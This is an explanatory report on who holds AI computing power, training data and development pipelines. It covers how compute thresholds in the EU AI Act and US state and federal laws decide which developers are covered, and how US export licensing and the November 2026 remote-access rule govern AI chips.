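# Who controls AI computing power, training data and development pipelines, and what limits the law sets

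## Computing power, data and development pipelines: who holds them today

An advanced AI model is a program that learns its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To build one, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind needs computing power (compute) to train and run the model, data for it to learn from, and a development pipeline, which is the series of steps from collecting the data through training and testing to release. Every AI product depends on these three things, which together are the substrate of AI. Whoever holds part of this substrate has some power over which models exist and who may use them.

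Private companies hold most AI computing power, training data and development pipelines. Governments that want influence over these resources therefore rely mainly on permits, legal duties and orders, and how far those measures reach depends on who holds each resource.

### How a model comes into being

Compute comes from AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. At full load, one such chip uses about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, according to figures in *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Developers train leading models on clusters, which are sets of chips linked to work on a single task. A large cluster fills a building. Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has over 220,000 Nvidia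 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP, and the two are easy to mix up. A cluster that performs 10^20 FLOP per second at full speed would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 FLOP, a total at which some lawmakers have set extra duties. In practice it would take longer, because not every chip runs at full speed throughout.

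To build a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, a developer first collects text, much of it from the public internet, and pays people to write or grade further examples. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the next steps as design, training, enhancement and deployment. During design, engineers decide how many layers the network will have, which data it will be trained on and how many times. During training, the computing cluster processes the data for weeks or months. The model predicts the next word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state. Checkpoints let engineers resume training after a hardware failure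 and also record how the model changed.

In the next stage, enhancement, the developer trains the raw model further on selected examples and feedback to make it more useful. The developer then tests the result, and staff often use it inside the company before anyone outside can. At release, some developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

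AI developers use much of their compute for work other than final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. A regulator who looked only at final runs would miss most of what the chips are used for. Models can also pose risks before release. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model in internal use may have easier access to the company's private code, and even to its own weights, than a model on the market.

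### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The standard case for using compute to govern AI comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They rated compute, data and algorithms (the code and methods that turn data into a model) on four properties, and compute scored high on all four.

Computing power is detectable. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as tens of thousands of households, a building up to the size of several football fields and a long permitting process. The paper rates datasets and training methods low on detectability. A dataset sits on ordinary-looking disks, and a training method may take up a few pages of code.

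Compute is also excludable. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. The owner of data or a method can keep it secret, but loses control once it is published, because copies cost almost nothing to make and remain after the original is taken down. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Data gets a medium rating for excludability, and algorithms get a low one.

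An inspector can quantify computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory. Data and algorithms are moderately quantifiable. The size of a text collection is easy to state, but a terabyte of spam is worth less than a terabyte of textbooks, and no common unit exists for the quality of a training method.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. A handful of firms make advanced chips. Data scores low on this property because almost anyone can gather text from the web, and algorithms score medium.

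The same paper also rates the trained model, and that rating explains much of the interest in acting early. Supply is concentrated because few developers can produce a leading model, but the model is a file that is hard to detect. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run. Once the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, controlling large clusters does little to stop small-scale use.

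Sastry and colleagues make a comparative argument and acknowledge its limits. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it. A specialized model can be dangerous even if it uses little compute, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds the practical objection that compute rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures, which no government has built an independent technical means of checking. Ansari also expects chip production to become less concentrated, perhaps before the hardware for such checks is ready.

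Compute is easy to measure when the chips are in a known building and the owner cooperates, but much harder when the owner has reasons to hide them, as estimates for China show. Two analysts working separately for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. (The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip; analysts convert other chips into it by comparing peak speeds.) They trusted the number only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders don't know how many chips have been smuggled in or how much computing Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips alone amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

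### From chip designer to developer

Several companies share control over AI computing power. Nvidia designed the chips that provided more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count; Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Most of these firms do not make their own chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

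The bottleneck in this supply chain has shifted. In late 2024 it was packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processor and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). During 2025 it became memory, and in the second half of that year four American chip designers took nearly the entire world supply. The same four used only about 11% of advanced processor wafers and could still outbid phone and PC makers for more. If a government wants to restrict a rival's chip production, the results depend on which link it targets and when.

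Most finished chips go to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. Industry's share of the compute in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and state-owned clusters are now a small part of the total.

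AI compute is distributed differently by country than by owner, because American companies also build abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is growing, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

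The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The error ranges are wide enough that the order of the first two is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so these five developers, with about 6.1 million between them, probably use only about a third of it. Much of the rest ranks advertisements, improves search results or serves other cloud customers.

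OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, so their access to compute is only as secure as their contracts. In some arrangements, the cloud company runs the developer's model for its own customers, and the developer may have no operational control over the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Anthropic, for example, leases computing power from SpaceX, which develops a competing model, Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the whole capacity of Colossus 1. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for this and further capacity, but that either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease followed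 by the 90-day notice period. He also wrote on X that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no such clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract had one.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing, which shows a monthly bill of about $3.1 billion at full delivery. The earliest date for termination notice is January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Planned spending may reach $120.5 billion by 2029, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (Ifeng, 2026), but SpaceX, a competitor, could take back hundreds of thousands of chips by the spring of 2027 without needing a reason or involving a regulator.

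Data cannot easily be counted this way, because the same web page can be in five developers' training sets at once while the publisher still has the original. Each developer alone holds the record of what it collected, filtered and used. The pipeline is even more closed. Weights, checkpoints, test results and logs belong to the developer, even when they are stored on rented machines. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours a customer bought, and may be able to tell training from inference by the pattern of use, but it does not usually know what the model can do. Sastry and colleagues write that until late 2023 the US government usually learned of a new model when the public did.

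### Six forms of control

Ownership is the simplest form of control. The owner of a computing cluster decides who uses it and for what, within the law. A contract gives the customer some of that control, but it binds only the parties and lasts only as long as its terms allow.

The other forms usually come from public law. A license is official permission that a company needs before it can lawfully do something, as with American exports of advanced chips. The burden is on the applicant to get it. A reporting duty is much lighter, because the company must tell an authority what it has or does but remains free to go ahead. For example, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required American companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. Registration is also a reporting duty if the authority only receives the filing and does not judge it.

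A right of inspection lets an outsider check a company's claims, which is important while companies report their own compute figures. The right need not come from a statute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers, who can decline. A stop order forbids an activity that is under way or about to begin. It depends on the lighter tools, since an authority cannot halt a training run it doesn't know about. The order must also reach someone able to carry it out, which on a rented cluster may mean the cluster's owner as well as the developer.

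Each form applies to the three inputs in a different way, and some of the combinations below exist only as proposals.

| Form of control | Compute | Data | Development pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Chips and data centers | The developer's stored copy; others may hold the same material | Weights, checkpoints, test results |
| Contract | Cloud lease with price and notice period | Paid access to an archive; work by data labelers | Testing by agreement |
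| License | Permission to export chips | Hard to enforce once copies circulate | Permission to train or release a model (proposed) |
| Reporting duty | Size and location of clusters | Description of the training data | Notice of large training runs; safety test results |
| Right of inspection | Counting chips, reading usage logs | Examining stored data and records | Access to the model and internal documents |
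| Stop order | Cutting off a cluster or a customer | Ban on further use, or deletion | Halt to training, internal use or release |

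## How the law decides which models and developers are covered

Most of the measures in that table apply only to some developers. Laws usually identify them with a compute threshold, which covers a model if its training took more than a stated number of operations. Export licenses for chips depend on the chip's speed instead. Several American laws also add a financial test, which keeps smaller companies out of the heavier duties.

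### Estimating training compute

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six.

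Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this example, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in use count in the formula. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model produces much of its own training material by practicing on problems, and a count of the original dataset leaves that material out. A developer can avoid both problems by multiplying the cluster's peak speed by the share of that speed it actually reaches and by the length of the run. At 40% of peak speed, the twelve-day run to 10^26 FLOP described earlier would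 take 29 days.

Outsiders often know neither the dataset nor the hardware used to train a model. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Without the developer's records, a regulator can't tell whether the law applies to a model like that.

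### Where the lines are

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The EU therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, whereas the American laws make it part of the definition of a covered model. The EU presumption applies regardless of the provider's revenue.

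California's SB 53, in the codified text on Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers developers that have used that much compute or intend to, so it can apply before a run is finished. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, have extra duties.

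The New York State Senate's original bill set a different test, requiring both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost. It also covered models made by distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. JD Supra reports that the version the governor signed in December 2025 applied to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer has the compute-cost test or the distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that lawmakers replaced a definition of "large" based on compute spending with California's revenue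 test.

Illinois copied the definition and the $500 million figure into its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026. It also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. The introduced text prints this number as "10✖26", which is literally 260, but the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), gives the intended number.

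| Law or bill | Compute line | Money test for heavier duties | Status | Who can change the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption) | None | In force | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year | In force | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Amended version takes effect January 1, 2027 | Legislature |
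| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Bill | Commerce official, upward only; otherwise Congress |

Far more models exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP than the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. The newest models on its list date from around mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. At the end of 2024 the count was about 20, and no known model had passed 10^26, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Epoch AI now estimates that two models are above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, with much less certainty, Claude Opus 4. It gives no estimate for several others, including OpenAI's o3.

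A firm count for December 2026 would need figures that leading developers mostly do not publish. The closest substitute is a projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* of 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, the American threshold will soon have the same problem as the European one, which already covers many models that are far from the leading edge.

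### Revenue and spending tests

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", even if it has no revenue. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months, counting its affiliates. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill sets the calculation date as the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can move up a tier mid-year.

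Because these are three-year totals, the lower revenue test requires an average of under $17 million a year, which a company that sells access to a frontier model can easily meet. Coverage at that tier therefore depends mostly on the $1 billion spending test. The top tier covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

The spending test was added after criticism of an earlier version. The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covered a developer only if it had earned more than $50 million in the preceding year, and classed it as "large" if it had earned more than $500 million. A lab with billions from investors but nothing to sell would not have been covered, whatever it trained. The Canary Institute's commentary calls this the "Ilya loophole",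 after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence it describes as worth $32 billion.

The July bill closes that gap only in its lowest tier. A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as "large", so a lab that spends $10 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents and publish a report when it released a model, but it would not have to register or hire an auditor. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use could be in that position. An "either/or" test would cover such a lab, but it would also cover companies with large revenues from other businesses and only a modest AI program.

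The bill defines spending as amounts paid or incurred for AI development, training, security and evaluation, however the company books them. A 2025 draft statute by Dean W. Ball instead counted spending as recognized under US accounting rules. The bill's definition gives a company less room to change the total through accounting choices. But developers use the same chips for training and for serving customers, and the definition includes no method for dividing the cost between the two.

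The state laws use a single revenue test, so they miss more of the heavy spenders. A startup that spends $3 billion a year and earns $400 million is not "large" in California, though it still has the basic duties. The revenue test works well for a lab inside a big company, because its affiliates' revenue counts too. The federal bill may be weaker here because its definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only control through an intermediary, while New York's also covers direct control.

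### Where compute and capability come apart

Lawmakers use training compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, a pattern known as scaling laws. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, California's governor questioned whether the threshold should depend on cost and the number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

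Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to keep compute thresholds, describe techniques that let developers get more capability from less training. One is to use more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can substitute for about 100 times as much training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, might then perform like one trained with 10^26. None of the threshold rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) counts the compute used to run a model.

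This gap is real, but exploiting it is expensive. The developer pays for extra training once but for extra inference with every answer, so a company with millions of users still has good reason to train a stronger model. Someone with one hard and dangerous problem to solve might accept the expense. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting inference compute toward the threshold. That would be hard to apply because, when training ends, nobody knows how much compute a customer will later use on a question.

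Distillation is a bigger problem for the American laws. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model could cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A company could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations while using only 10^25, and the existing "teacher" model may well belong to a competitor. They propose that regulators adjust for this reduction when calculating the compute of a model built this way. New York had a simpler solution, a distillation clause, but dropped it. Recital 111 of the AI Act partly addresses the problem by counting compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute. The Act doesn't specify whether the compute used to train the teacher should also count.

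Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but did not settle whether fine-tuning counted toward it. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos analyzed, fine-tuning brought a statistically significant gain, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original training compute. They suggested counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of that compute. The state laws and the federal bill are stricter and count all of it. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10% of that amount for fine-tuning, the total is 1.045 × 10^26 FLOP. That exceeds California's threshold, but under the 15% rule the fine-tuning would not have counted and the model would have stayed below 10^26.

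Under the stricter wording, if a small company downloads an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly, the new version's total is also above 10^26. The definitions do not make clear whether the original developer's compute counts as the small company's. If so, hundreds of firms that never had a large cluster could qualify as frontier developers.

Another kind of modification is model expansion, in which engineers enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model that would need 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch could need just under 10^26.

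Of the objections to compute thresholds, efficiency gains are the hardest to answer with better counting. A dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP one year may take much less a few years later, so a model with that capability could fall below the threshold even if all its compute is counted. California's legislature accepted this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

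### Revising the line or measuring capability

Lawmakers could revise the threshold regularly, but they would have reasons both to raise and to lower it. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as budgets grow, which favors raising it, but better methods also allow models below the threshold to have dangerous capabilities, so there is a case for lowering it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them by regulation. The bill tells the official to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, but only Congress could lower the compute line in response, by passing another law. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from placing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The Canary Institute's commentary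 asks the sponsors to reverse the provision on raising thresholds so that the official can lower the line. Letting the official move the line in either direction would fit the bill's own criteria better.

California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of the models and developers covered, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General write the definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compromise in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date.

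The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by delegated act but has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Ansari's survey of September 2026 still lists the threshold as 10^25.

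Lawmakers could also decide coverage by what a model can do instead of using training compute as a proxy. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 partly took this approach, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Efficiency gains would not have weakened this test, because it set a fixed level of performance. The legislature removed this test from the final version.

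One practical weakness of capability tests is their timing. A developer can work out before a training run starts whether it will pass 10^26, but can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. By then the weights could be stolen, and staff may already be using the model. The result also depends on who runs the tests and how hard they try to bring out dangerous behavior. This is why Ansari treats compute as a useful first filter but insufficient alone, and why most defenders of thresholds want capability tests to follow. The compute threshold can then be fairly low, provided that crossing it triggers only a notification and some testing.

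EU law allows such a two-step system, since the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators to its threshold. The Commission's research arm published studies in October 2025 on compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach as possible criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But for 2026, the Commission kept the review of the compute threshold among its priorities and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

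## Licenses for AI chips and for remote use of them

A compute threshold imposes duties on developers based on the models they train, while an export license applies earlier, before the chips reach the company that will use them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS rules long covered only things that someone ships or sends, but since November 2026 they have also covered some chips that stay in place while a distant customer uses them over a network.

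### How an export license works

An exporter first looks up the item on a control list, which classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and the servers that contain them as 4A090. The exporter then checks which country group the destination belongs to. Country Group D:5 contains 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must also consider who will receive the item, who owns that company and what it will do with the item. Any of these facts alone can create a license requirement. For example, a chip that could go to a Norwegian company without a license needs one if the company's parent is in Beijing.

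License requirements based on use depend on what the exporter knows, and "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. A seller with good reason to suspect a use that requires a license cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

If the transaction needs a license, BIS and other agencies judge the application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they don't presume denial. A change of review policy can therefore open a market even if the license requirement stays the same. The rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another, transfers inside a foreign country, and chips that foreign factories make with American technology, such as processors from TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

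BIS scores a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. TPP measures peak speed and leaves out memory, so BIS sometimes adds a separate memory test.

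### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

Starting in October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips, mainly to China and other countries of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, extended the license requirement to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers, giving the first the widest access and restricting the third (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). An exception for small orders let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

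On May 13, 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A press release does not repeal a regulation, so the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the announcement was itself a rule. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew that final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

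The delay caused confusion about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The Diffusion Rule moved part of that requirement elsewhere in the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, so companies wondered whether it had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

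The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026, along with its country tiers, low-volume exception and control on model weights. Export law can still apply to a finished model, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

### Selling older chips to China

By then BIS had loosened its policy on direct sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (TPP 20,919) qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000) does not.

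To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. The exporter must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe how the Chinese recipient will screen its customers.

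Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The chips are made abroad, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they do. In a memo titled *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes this as an export fee in the form of an import tariff. IAPS doubts that the fee would survive a court challenge, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but thinks Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue because they benefit from the arrangement.

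IAPS objects mainly to the quantity. It puts the initial cap at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, because the 50% applies to all American sales since the product's launch, and expects the cap to grow by about 150,000 a quarter at first. IAPS equates the initial cap to about two years of Chinese chip production, but the estimates it cites, of 227,400 to 606,400 comparable chips a year, imply one and a half to four years. IAPS also writes that the sales would double China's access to AI compute. However, 900,000 more chips would add only about a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in a rough estimate reported by ChinaTalk, since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

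The memo also argues that BIS cannot check most of the certifications. An American customer whose order is late may complain, but a foundry has no reason to report how it divided its capacity. Once the chips are in China, BIS can threaten little except to refuse future licenses, and a buyer who already has several hundred thousand chips may not mind. BIS answers that the cap and the supply conditions keep China's computing capacity from exceeding America's. The cap limits the number of chips, whatever happens to them later. The promises about remote users and security are much weaker, because they depend on the recipient to keep them.

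The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary's data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. Until November, however, that company could apparently rent H200s in Malaysia from someone else.

### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, partly because data centers there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, a data center operator with an office in Singapore, is under suspicion.

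BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, November 19, while BIS still collects comments. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

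Under the central provision, new section 744.24, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

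The rule counts linked data centers as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. It defines linked data centers as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This definition does not obviously cover a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. That customer would find it difficult to spread one training run over ten separate networks, but could use them without difficulty to answer users' requests or run many small experiments.

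The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center starts with European customers and later gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even though no chip has moved. The rule covers whoever has the hardware, including an operator that took no part in importing it. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

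Suppliers must now also obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether restricted persons own or control them. If the center refuses or cannot answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A customer based in an unrestricted country can also bring the transaction under the rule by training models for a Chinese company, or merely by providing models to one, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

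Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027 and notes that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. Operators can't control how fast BIS decides.

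The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users of an online shop or social network. The system must do nothing else, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips in Singapore to choose which shoes to show a customer, but it loses the exemption if the same system also writes the product descriptions.

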